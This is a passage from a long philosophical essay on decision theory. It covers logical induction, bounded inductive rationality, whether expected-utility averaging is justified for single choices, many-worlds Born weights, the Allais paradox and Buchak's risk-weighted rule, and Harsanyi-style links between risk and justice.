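So a reasoner has a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.91 for a 7, since one that kept assigning 0.91 to distant digits would keep losing to a simple strategy it could have worked out. But good credences don't always match recent results. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in which one distant digit of pi settles the first sentence, another settles the next ten, a third settles the next hundred, and so on. Each sentence is true if its digit is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should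 give every sentence a probability of 0.5, even though a billion in a row may turn out to be true. The inductor learns to do this, because a single digit settles all billion sentences and so they count as only one result.

### Whether the digits are unpredictable

These results about pi assume that its distant digits are hard to predict, which has not been proved. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, nobody even knows whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Pi is a fixed number, so its digits can be random only relative to what a reasoner can compute.

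It is generally very hard to prove that no efficient program can do something, so theories of pseudorandomness usually assume without proof that certain problems are hard, and these assumptions can be wrong.

A logical inductor meets its criterion without any of these assumptions. If an efficient program could predict the Ackermann digits of pi, some trader would use it, and the prices would eventually reflect its predictions. We need the assumption that no such program exists only to work out that the inductor will settle on 10%.

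### Slow learning

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches through possible prices by brute force and simulates more and more traders. It also provides no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about, so it doesn't resolve Savage's worry about the effort that thinking takes.

A deeper problem is that its guarantees concern only what happens eventually. They put no useful limit on how long the program will keep making errors or how large the errors will be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, and the same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out any credence in any sentence on a given day. Someone with a credence of 0.91 that the billionth digit of pi is a 7 hasn't violated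 it, so long as they would eventually learn to do better with other digits.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. This makes it hard to use as a standard for people or machines with a deadline. Still, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents the theory as one answer for a program that must judge what another program will do before it can prove anything about that program.

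Confirmed examples also cannot always make the inductor certain of a true generalization. Suppose every whole number has a certain property, but the prover can never prove this in general. Even if the property is confirmed for each number in turn, the inductor's probability that all numbers have it will settle below 1. Gaifman wanted a reasoner to become certain in such cases, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also approach full coherence.

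A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have done well so far, whereas the heuristic estimator described in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) would reason from the structure of the problem. The paper builds on a principle that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022, which is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't. Someone who gives each of two distant digits of pi a 1/10 chance of being a 7 could use this principle to give a 1/100 chance that both are 7s, without a record of earlier pairs. This might suit a person with only one question to answer, but they would have to accept the principle without the kind of guarantee that the trading argument provides.

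### From credences to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer argue in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that an agent can't choose actions just by putting these probabilities into the expected utility formula, because the formula needs values for the actions that the agent doesn't take.

They give the example of a program that must choose between two options. One pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the program is going to choose the certain 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A program that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would take the certain 0.5, it would know that the other option was worth 1, and would choose that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, it would know that this was worth nothing, and would choose the certain 0.5. Either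 way, what it knew about its own choice would be false.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid this problem by having their agent learn only from the rewards it receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can use many hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

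The agent has to meet two requirements. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, so that for large T the average

(1/T) Σ (estimateₜ − rewardₜ)

is at most 0, or as close to 0 as one likes. It must also have good grounds for rejecting advice. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

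Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid having to test anything by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can give a higher estimate. Together, the two requirements constrain what the agent chooses.

Suppose the agent can either take a guaranteed payment or bet on a distant binary digit of pi, receiving 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Each round uses a more distant digit, and the guaranteed payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. We assume again that the agent can't predict the digits and that half of them are 1s.

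One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so after some point the agent can no longer reject this hypothesis and must always estimate at least that amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. When the agent tests it, the rewards average 0.5, more than promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either, nor similar hypotheses that promise 0.499 or 0.4999.

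The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the certain payment is 0.4, and be at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These minimums average 0.55. Since the agent mustn't overestimate, it must earn an average of 0.55. It would earn only 0.5 by always betting or by always taking the certain payment. To earn 0.55, it must bet in nearly all the rounds where the certain payment is 0.4 and take the certain payment in nearly all the others. It would do the same if it had a credence of 0.5 in each digit and maximised expected reward.

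The general theorem covers any series of options whose payoffs are pseudorandom relative to the agent's computing power. If an efficient program can calculate their mean payoffs, the agent will eventually earn at least those means on average. The proof does not require a digit to have more than one value. The agent learns to value the bet at 0.5 because it can't tell the rounds with a 1 from those with a 0.

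### An auction among hypotheses

An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, while those that promise too little accumulate it.

Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can recover from bad luck. In one schedule that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total grows without limit, but the average amount given out per round shrinks toward zero. The agent's average overestimate per round can't exceed this amount, which is about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 after a million.

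The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was going to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which would break the second requirement.

Like logical induction, this method can be extremely slow. Under the same schedule, the hundredth hypothesis would need a number of rounds with more than 2,000 digits to save 0.5 from its allowance alone. A good hypothesis late in the list might be unable to outbid a guaranteed payment of just under 0.5 until then. Other schedules would be faster, but the theorem puts no limit on how long the agent can take to start choosing well. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer accept this, and say that no theory could give the odds at which to bet on a particular unproved conjecture. Their agent must learn to treat distant binary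 digits as even bets, but it needn't do so at first.

The theorem also takes the rewards as given and adds them up across rounds. If the rewards are dollars, the agent learns to earn as many dollars as it can on average. It will do this even if its owner would prefer a steadier income with a lower average, unless someone first converts the dollars into utilities.

The result therefore supports averaging for agents who face many decisions. Someone buying a single $8 ticket on the billionth digit of pi can base their credence of 0.1 on the long record of other digits. But that record won't offset a loss, and the theorem doesn't give them a reason to multiply the credence by the prize when they bet only once.

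## Whether averaging is justified for a single choice in a single world

Someone who buys one ticket on a digit of pi and never bets again is in much the same position as a man whom the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined in 1878. The man must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black card, and the other has twenty-five black cards and one red card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black card everlasting misery. Peirce thought the man should obviously draw from the mostly red pack, but found it hard to say why.

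The difficulty came from Peirce's view that a probability of 25/26 means about 25 in 26 draws come out red over a long series, because the man will draw only once. If he chooses the red pack and draws the black card, having reasoned well is no comfort. If he draws a red card, Peirce could see this only as a happy accident. Adding in all the other risks of the man's life doesn't help, because their number is finite and their average result is uncertain too.

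Peirce concluded that the man must care about more than his own fate. He wrote that "logic is rooted in the social principle." A soldier may run at a wall expecting to be shot, because he knows the fort will fall if the whole regiment runs with him. In the same way, the man should choose as he would if he cared equally about everyone who ever faces such a choice. He need not be that selfless himself, as long as he sees that a selfless person would be reasoning well and copies them. Since humanity may die out, he must also hope that the community of reasoners will continue without limit.

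If a million people face the two packs and all choose the red one, about 961,500 of them will be happy. If they all choose the black one, about 38,500 will. Expected utility can then average over real outcomes, with other people in place of branches. But a man who cares only about himself seems to have just as good a reason to choose the red pack, and Peirce can't explain what it is. We would like to say that the man will probably be one of the 961,500, but that is a probability about a single case, which Peirce had declared meaningless.

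Peirce's example is also easier than most decisions. It has only two possible outcomes, so anyone who wants a better chance of the better one will choose the red pack, whether or not they calculate an average. The donor who can either save one patient for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand has to decide how much a small chance of a large benefit is worth. A reason to prefer better odds does not by itself justify deciding this by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability.

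### A hundred tosses

A more modest defence of averaging relies on the many risks one person takes. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalls offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would gladly make a hundred such bets. The expected gain from a hundred tosses is $5,000. The player would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer tosses, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

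Samuelson thought his colleague was mistaken. Over 100 tosses, the worst possible loss also grows, from $100 to $10,000, and anyone who maximises expected utility has to consider it. Samuelson proved that if a player would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they should refuse the whole series. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, such a player would rather skip the last one, so 99 tosses are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

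For example, suppose a player's utility is −2^(−x/100), where x is their total gain in dollars. Their utility is −1 before playing, −0.25 after one win and −2 after one loss, so a single toss has an expected utility of −1.125 and the player refuses it. Each further toss multiplies the expected utility by 1.125, and after a hundred it is about −130,000. The player is almost certain to come out ahead, but the unlikely losses are so bad for them that they outweigh the likely gains.

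Few people are like this. The player's utility can never rise above zero, so they would also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning a billion dollars. Samuelson warned in a footnote that his theorem might not apply to people who would accept a single toss if they were richer, and his colleague may have had a utility function to which it doesn't apply. Suppose that each dollar below his current wealth mattered 2.5 times as much to him as each dollar above it. One toss would then be worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, but two would be worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25. He could therefore refuse one toss and accept two while maximising expected utility.

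Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that it is "quite usual" for expected utility maximisers to accept a long series of good bets that they would refuse one at a time. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds the opposite for the utility functions economists use most. If utility is −1/wealth, a person must have at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses but at least $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $1,102 would accept one toss but refuse eleven, because eleven losses in a row, a 1 in 2,048 chance, would leave them with $2.

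If players use expected utility to decide whether a long run of bets is worth entering, the long run can't be their reason for using it. The law of large numbers implies that an average far below the expected value is improbable over many bets, so someone who asks why improbable outcomes should count for less can ask the same about an improbable run of losses.

Samuelson showed that preferences can form a cycle if one avoids weighing outcomes and simply chooses whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, Y changes nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X will probably turn out better than Y, and Y better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z has about a 74% chance of turning out better than X.

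Samuelson did find some truth in the idea of safety in numbers. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss, but the owners become safer when they divide the same ships among more people. Similarly, his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which have an expected gain of $50 and a largest possible loss of $100. If the stakes are small enough, anybody with a smooth utility function will accept favorable odds. But Peirce's man and the donor can't divide their choices into smaller ones.

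### Papineau's challenge and Price's reply

Perhaps nobody has a good reason to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. David Papineau takes this view in *Many Minds are No Worse than One* (1996) and uses it to defend a version of many worlds in which an observer's mind divides along with everything else.

Papineau thinks there is no agreed justification for choosing by objective probabilities, or for estimating them from observed frequencies. The law of large numbers doesn't settle the second problem, because it implies only that an observed frequency will *probably* be close to the true probability.

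Papineau therefore suggests that a believer in many worlds should simply stipulate that Born weights have both uses. If asked why, the believer can reply that they have as good a justification as everybody else, "namely, no good justification at all". A physicist in a branching universe estimates a Born weight from a frequency and hopes not to be on a branch with misleading results, just as a physicist in a single world has to hope that the sample isn't misleading. Papineau thinks the common belief that only one result occurs plays no part in either use of probability, so we could drop that belief without changing how we reason or act.

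Papineau (2007) went further in *Probabilities and Choices in Many Worlds*, where he called orthodox thinking about chance and choice "a philosophical mess" and said that many worlds does at least as well and perhaps better. The quantum version of the donor's case suggests one way it could do better. With branching, the ten lives the donor saves in expectation are the weighted total of survivors who really exist on some branches.

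In *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, Papineau and Rowe (2023) make a related point with a bet on a horse. Someone has a 90% chance of winning £100, but the horse loses. Papineau and Rowe deny that anything good has happened to this person, since a chance of money won't buy food. If a quantum measurement decided the race, a believer in many worlds could say that the money exists on branches with 90% of the weight.

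Price thinks Papineau makes the one-world view look worse than it is and the many-worlds view look better than it is. On his view, a probability is a guide to acting in ignorance, like a map for finding water, so people who have adopted it don't need a further reason to follow it. This holds even if the probabilities don't all correspond to a single physical property, just as it isn't mysterious that hungry people look for food, though food isn't a single kind of substance.

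Price also explains why people in a single world can give little weight to an unlikely victim. Someone who agrees to an operation with a very small risk of losing their legs gives little thought to that possible future self because they are confident that no such person will exist. The smaller the risk, the closer they are to certain. In a branching universe the legless person will exist, so the patient needs another reason to discount that person's suffering, and Price argues that nobody has supplied one.

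Price's account deals well with Peirce's puzzle. The man is much more confident that he will draw a red card from the red pack than from the black one, and he needs no community or long series to act on that confidence. But the account doesn't settle how much a chance of a good outcome is worth. The donor can accept that a credence of 0.01 is a guide to action and still wonder whether a 1% chance of saving a thousand people is worth as much as saving ten for certain.

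### Whether the Born weights need branches

Many worlds would have a clearer advantage if it alone could explain where quantum probabilities come from. Wallace argues that only believers in branching can use the proof he developed from Deutsch's work, because in a single world something has to break the symmetry between the possible results. Steeger (2022), in *One world is (probably) just as good as many*, disputes this using the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and the wave function guides its motion. The atom in the box is in one half all along, and measuring it gives one result.

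The proof requires that only the quantum state matter to the agent. In pilot-wave theory, the atom also has a position, so moving the prize from "left" to "right" can turn a winner into a loser while leaving the quantum state unchanged once the records are gone. Steeger replies that nobody can learn the exact position before the measurement. He defines an event's chance as the credence a person ought to have in it, given the theory and any background information that people can reliably obtain. This information includes the wave function but not the exact position, so the chances depend only on the wave function, and the symmetry argument again yields the Born rule.

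In *Many worlds or one* (2024), March objects to limiting the background information to what people can obtain. David Lewis, whose definition of chance Steeger adapts, allowed any fact about the past, however hard to discover. By that definition, the exact launch of a deterministic coin makes the chance of heads 0 or 1. The atom's position is also a past fact, and pilot-wave theorists can hardly exclude it, because they use it to explain why a detector registered the atom on the left rather than the right.

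According to March, a branching universe contains no such hidden fact. Before the measurement, all the later observers share a single physical state. They can pick out their future branch only by saying "this one" or by describing what will happen on it, and neither gives them usable information in advance.

March agrees that a similar derivation works in pilot-wave theory for what the philosopher Wayne Myrvold calls epistemic chances. An event has an epistemic chance of 2/3 if, after one works out how the system will change, every reasonable set of starting credences gives the event a credence very close to 2/3. For example, a vigorously tossed coin has an epistemic chance of 1/2 of landing heads. For epistemic chances, it is right to consider only information that people can obtain.

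If March is right, many worlds keeps an advantage in explaining objective chance. This makes little difference to someone deciding whether to sign the form about olives and chocolate, because they can use only the information they have. In either theory, that information supports a credence or weight of 2/3 for "right". Steeger also uses a version of the proof that doesn't involve utility. This version yields the weights but doesn't show that anyone should use them to calculate an average.

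### The Allais choices

The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern support averaging even for a single choice, because they don't require anyone to play a lottery more than once. The question is then whether a reasonable person has to obey the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that make many people doubt one of them, the independence axiom.

Suppose somebody will draw one ticket from a hundred. The first choice is between gambles A and B, and the second is between C and D:

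| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are almost the same (10% and 11%) and the prize in D is much bigger.

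No utilities fit both choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1, and winning $5 million has a utility of x. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be less than 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be more than 1.1.

The table shows how the choices conflict with independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover the last column, A looks exactly like C, and B like D. Savage admitted that he made the Allais choices himself at first and changed his mind after setting out the gambles as tickets.

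One defense of the choices is that winning nothing in B is worse than winning nothing in D, because the chooser would regret having given up a guaranteed million. The two outcomes could then have different utilities, and the choices would no longer break the axiom. This may be true of some people, but others say they aren't worried about regret and simply value the guarantee that A provides.

### Buchak's rule

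The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these people with a theory from her 2013 book. She thinks an agent has an attitude to risk that its utilities and probabilities don't capture. Two people may agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but disagree about how much a small chance of something wonderful can make up for a poor result in the other cases.

To apply her rule, list the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting at least uₖ. The value of the gamble is

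u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it.

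Let $5 million have a utility of 2. The chance of getting at least a million from B is 0.99 and the chance of getting five million is 0.1, so the cautious agent values B at 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. The four gambles compare as follows:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The cautious agent chooses A and D, as Allais expected, while an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities chooses B and D.

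With the same r, a donor who values every life equally would treat a 1% chance of saving a thousand people as worth 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 lives, so they would save the one patient. Peirce's man would still draw from the red pack, because 25/26 squared is about 0.92 and 1/26 squared is about 0.0015. We can therefore explain why the man should prefer the red pack without showing that the donor should average.

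Buchak's rule also fits the choices of Samuelson's colleague, even if every dollar matters equally to him. Under the rule, he would value one toss at −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25 and refuse it, but he would value a hundred tosses, judged as a single gamble, at about $4,150. That is close to the $5,000 that averaging gives, so a long run of successes would support Buchak's rule almost as well as it supports averaging.

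Buchak's rule depends on how people group their choices. If the colleague judged each toss separately, he would refuse all hundred and give up an almost certain gain. He can avoid this by judging the tosses together. But most lives contain many independent risks, and someone who considers them all together will treat most small gambles nearly as an expected utility maximiser would. The rule makes the most difference to a choice like the donor's, if the stakes are much larger than in the person's other decisions.

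### Paying for a plan and then abandoning it

The usual argument against violating independence is that it can turn a person into a money pump, as *Why you must maximize expected utility* mentions in its case for the axioms. Suppose the cautious agent owns gamble B but prefers A, so they pay $100 to exchange B for A. Someone then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 11.

If it is above 11, the agent receives $1 million, as they would have with B. If it is 11 or below, the agent is again guaranteed $1 million, but somebody now offers to exchange it for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By Buchak's rule this chance is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the guaranteed $1 million, so the agent pays another $100 to make the exchange. They always end up with what B would have given them, minus $100 or $200.

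An agent who foresees the second offer won't pay for the first exchange, but they can still lose money in another way. Suppose they start with A and know the later offer is coming. They expect to accept it if the ticket is 11 or below, which would in effect turn A into B, so they would pay $100 now to cancel the offer. They end up with $1 million minus $100, though they could have had the full million by refusing the exchange when it came.

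The main reply is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent who starts with A plans to refuse the exchange and then refuses it, so they keep the whole million and have no reason to pay for protection from their later self. If they start with B, they can pay once for A and keep it, which is sensible by their standards.

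Critics object that a resolute agent sometimes has to act against what they would prefer if they considered the situation afresh. Once the agent knows the ticket is 11 or below, the other 89 tickets can't affect what they win. It seems odd to refuse a gamble they would otherwise accept, merely because of tickets that nobody drew. The resolute agent can answer that they chose A for the guarantee, and that a guarantee is a feature of the whole plan.

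This disagreement is very close to the original one about independence. The axiom requires that what happens on tickets 12 to 100 not affect a preference about the other eleven, and the critic of resolute choice requires the same after the draw. Money pumps show that a cautious agent has to choose between keeping their plans and following their preferences at each moment, which is a real disadvantage. But they don't show that someone who keeps their plans will lose money, and they are even weaker against someone who, like Peirce's man, will get no second offer.

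### Whether branches would answer Buchak

Suppose a quantum measurement picks the ticket, so that each ticket comes up on branches with a total weight of 0.01. Part of the case for caution then seems to disappear. In a single world, a person who chooses B might end up with nothing, in which case the five million they might have won exists nowhere. With branching, choosing B is certain to produce a spread of outcomes whose weighted average utility is 1.09. Someone might think it makes sense to choose the option with the largest average because this average is guaranteed.

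But if we use Born weights as the probabilities in Buchak's formula, the wave function fixes the formula's value for B as firmly as it fixes the average. That value is 0.9901 for any agent with the same r. An agent who prefers A can say that they care especially about how badly things go on the worst branches. The existence of all the branches makes both numbers certain, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should maximise.

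Wallace's proof closes this gap only with a further assumption. Buchak's rule gives the same value to any two acts that put the same total weight on each reward, so an agent who follows it can accept Wallace's symmetry argument and the Born weights. They can also agree that putting more weight on the better of two rewards is an improvement. But they reject the step where Wallace replaces an intermediate reward with an equally good measurement and treats the value of the whole act as unchanged. The axiom that justifies this step, diachronic consistency, requires the agent to go along with what their later selves on every branch would prefer.

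In the ticket example, the later selves on tickets 1 to 11 would exchange their million for the further gamble, and those on the other tickets have nothing to exchange. Diachronic consistency therefore requires the earlier agent to prefer B to A. Someone who likes A because every successor gets a million will reject that requirement, just as they would reject independence in a single world. They may even feel more entitled to reject it with many worlds, because the successors with nothing and those with five million would all exist.

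Evidence for many worlds would therefore not settle whether a person who chooses once should average. Further experiments with Allais's gambles would not settle it either, because both sides already accept that many people choose A and D. Defenders of averaging need to show that a resolute agent violates standards the agent already accepts, without assuming that tickets nobody drew are irrelevant. Buchak would lose much of her case if her critics could explain every reasonable instance of caution by something in the outcomes themselves, such as regret or the loss of security, because the utilities could then include it. But her critics would have to do this without describing the outcomes so finely that expected utility theory permits every choice.

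## Whether alternatives that all exist should be weighed like different people

If every branch exists, a gamble resembles a division of goods among people. Someone who cares about those who get least may then refuse to judge the gamble by its average outcome. Phil Goetz makes the same comparison in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* but concludes that we should average in both cases.

Goetz considers two actions, each with ten equally likely results. The first gives one future self a utility of 101 and the other nine 0. The second gives all ten a utility of 10. The averages are 10.1 and 10, so anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the first. If the ten futures are branches that all exist, this choice looks like complete indifference to inequality among ten people. Goetz sees no reason to use one rule for future selves and another for separate people, since von Neumann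 and Morgenstern's axioms seem about equally reasonable in both cases. He concludes that we must either become average utilitarians, who judge a society by its average welfare, or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

### Utilities, people and ignorance

Several commenters thought Goetz had misunderstood what the numbers represent. Suppose 101 and 10 are amounts of welfare, and the agent's utility is the square root of welfare. The unequal action then has an expected utility of 0.1 × √101, or about 1.0, and the equal action has about 3.2, so the agent should choose equality. If 101 and 10 are already utilities, then by definition the agent prefers a one in ten chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, to the middle outcome for certain. Goetz replied that he had meant utilities all along, and that the agent must still average them. He is right, but his conclusion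 is then less shocking, because someone can be indifferent to inequality of utility and still care a great deal about inequality of welfare.

Another reply was that different people are parts of the same outcome, while alternative futures are not. Goetz imagined giving away one balloon a day in a nursing home where Veronica likes balloons slightly more than Betty does, and neither remembers who got the last one. He thought independence required giving Veronica the balloon every day. A commenter answered that the giver can assign utilities to whole histories, rank highest a history in which Betty gets some of the balloons, and keep count of who has received them. This giver maximises expected utility without adding up the two women's pleasure.

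The comparison also depends heavily on many worlds. In a single world, the ten futures represent one agent's ignorance about which one will happen. Only one of the ten selves will exist, so none of them ends up with less than another. One commenter remarked that if probabilities are only in the mind, so are these future selves, and averaging over them is much less like averaging over people.

Wei Dai identified independence as the axiom that doesn't carry over to people. For groups, it would mean that adding the same person to two groups never changes which is better. But someone who always prefers a smaller gap between the best-off and the worst-off would prefer a pair with utilities of 5 and 5 to a pair with 1 and 3. If a third person with a utility of 2 joins each pair, the gaps become 3 and 2, and the preference reverses. Another commenter suspected that independence assumes too much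 even for one person's gambles, since it isn't obviously irrational to dislike variation in one's own prospects.

Even if all the axioms carried over, they wouldn't favor average over total utilitarianism. The two differ only when the number of people changes, and nothing in a lottery corresponds to that, because probabilities always add up to 1.

### Harsanyi's sum and Diamond's coin

The economist John Harsanyi had connected gambles with justice more carefully half a century earlier, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries obey the expected utility axioms, and that the moral ranking of lotteries does too. He also assumed that society should be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. It follows that the moral ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum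 of people's utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with two people and some fruit. The first person would like an apple and the second a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Consider two ways of using a coin to decide who gets what:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same luck | apple, strawberry | coconut, coconut |
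| Opposite luck | apple, coconut | coconut, strawberry |

Each person has an even chance of the fruit they want in both rows. The rows are therefore equally good for each person, and so equally good overall. Let V be the moral utility of an outcome, and set V(coconut, coconut) to 0. Since the moral ranking goes by expected utility,

½ V(apple, strawberry) = ½ V(apple, coconut) + ½ V(coconut, strawberry).

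Doubling both sides shows that the value of satisfying both people equals the sum of the values of satisfying each one alone, so treating them equally adds no further value.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in this sum need not be amounts of welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2, so the equal division is better. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the same square root makes a guaranteed 5 units better for one person than an even chance of 10 or 0. If we also assume that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem links the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk.

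Goetz was therefore right that the two questions are connected. But someone who is cautious about risks to their own welfare should give extra weight to the worse-off rather than ignore inequality. Reaching utilitarianism also requires arguing that people should be neutral about those risks, and the philosopher John Broome finds that neutrality implausible at first sight.

Goetz turns one person's uncertainty into many real people. Harsanyi's second argument goes the other way. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of taking the place of anyone in society, so the many real people become the possibilities that one person is uncertain about. In a passage that *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes, he concludes that the observer will value the society at the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals".

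In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that the moral ranking shouldn't obey independence. In his example, described in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. Giving the good to A is exactly as good as giving it to B, so independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to A. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a chance, or what Diamond called a "fair shake". According to *Fairness and risk attitudes*, respecting that judgement means giving up State Dominance for social choices, which is roughly the principle that a policy can't be better overall if it is no better however the coin lands.

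Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions. The first, which contradicts independence, is that when two policies are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better for them, tossing a fair coin between the policies is better than choosing either. The second, which is weaker than independence, is that a mixture of two equally good policies in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3. Together with some standard conditions, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For example, if A and B have expected utilities a and b, welfare might be a + b + ab. Giving the good to A then produces welfare of 1, while tossing a coin produces 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

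### Wine, steak and outcomes that never meet

Independence seems safer for one person's lotteries than for groups of people because only one prize in a lottery will exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended the axiom this way, as did Paul Samuelson in 1952. Epstein and Segal illustrate the point with someone who finds a bottle of wine exactly as good as a steak. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of wine and a 1/3 chance of steak should be as good to this person as one with the chances reversed. But two thirds of a bottle with a third of a steak may be a much better or worse dinner than a third of a bottle with two thirds of a steak, because wine and steak affect each other's value when someone has both.

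If every outcome occurs, this defence fails as it stands, because the wine and the steak both exist. A believer in many worlds can repair part of it by pointing out that no successor gets both, so the wine can't improve the taste of a steak on another branch. But people also care about how lives compare. Someone can still dislike inequality between two islands after learning that no ship can sail between them. The original defence also ruled out such comparisons, because in a single world a lottery winner has no losing counterpart. The repaired version rules out only effects on what each successor experiences.

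In Price's example, a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child gets less under the second will, but Price thinks many people would call it worse because it is unjust. The same choice can be posed with seven equally weighted branches in place of the children. In a single world, a free 6/7 chance of an extra $100 is plainly worth having. But if all seven successors will exist, someone who prefers equal bequests could refuse the extra money as unjust. Refusing seems a poor choice, since it helps none of the successors, but the usual defence of independence doesn't show that it is irrational.

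### Something new to care about

Price argues against Wallace's axioms that many worlds gives people whole sets of branches to care about, and that they needn't rank these sets by the Born-weighted average. To show why somebody might want a different ranking, he imagines that a shark bites off his right leg and a hospital offers to attach a mirror copy of his left leg. There is a small risk that he will lose the other leg too, which seems worth taking. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, remove the copy's good leg and leave a legless twin in another ward. He is now much less happy about the operation, and it doesn't help to be certain that he will be the one with two legs, or to hear that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight.

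The story may support less than Price wants, because the surgeons harm the twin in order to help Price, whereas an unlucky successor's suffering does nothing to help a lucky one. Still, the story makes it easy to understand why someone might care about low-weight successors. Price suggests that such a person might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of modest gains to others. The same person might happily buy lottery tickets, because most successors would lose a trivial sum and one would be certain to win the jackpot.

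Greaves replied in a 2007 panel discussion that all the successors are the agent's own future selves, while justice concerns different people. Price answers that the only self who matters to decision theory is the one making the choice. He imagines someone whose decision will affect a group of children, and who then learns that they will be reborn as one of the children. If this person already cared about all the children equally, rationality doesn't require them to start calculating which child they are likely to become.

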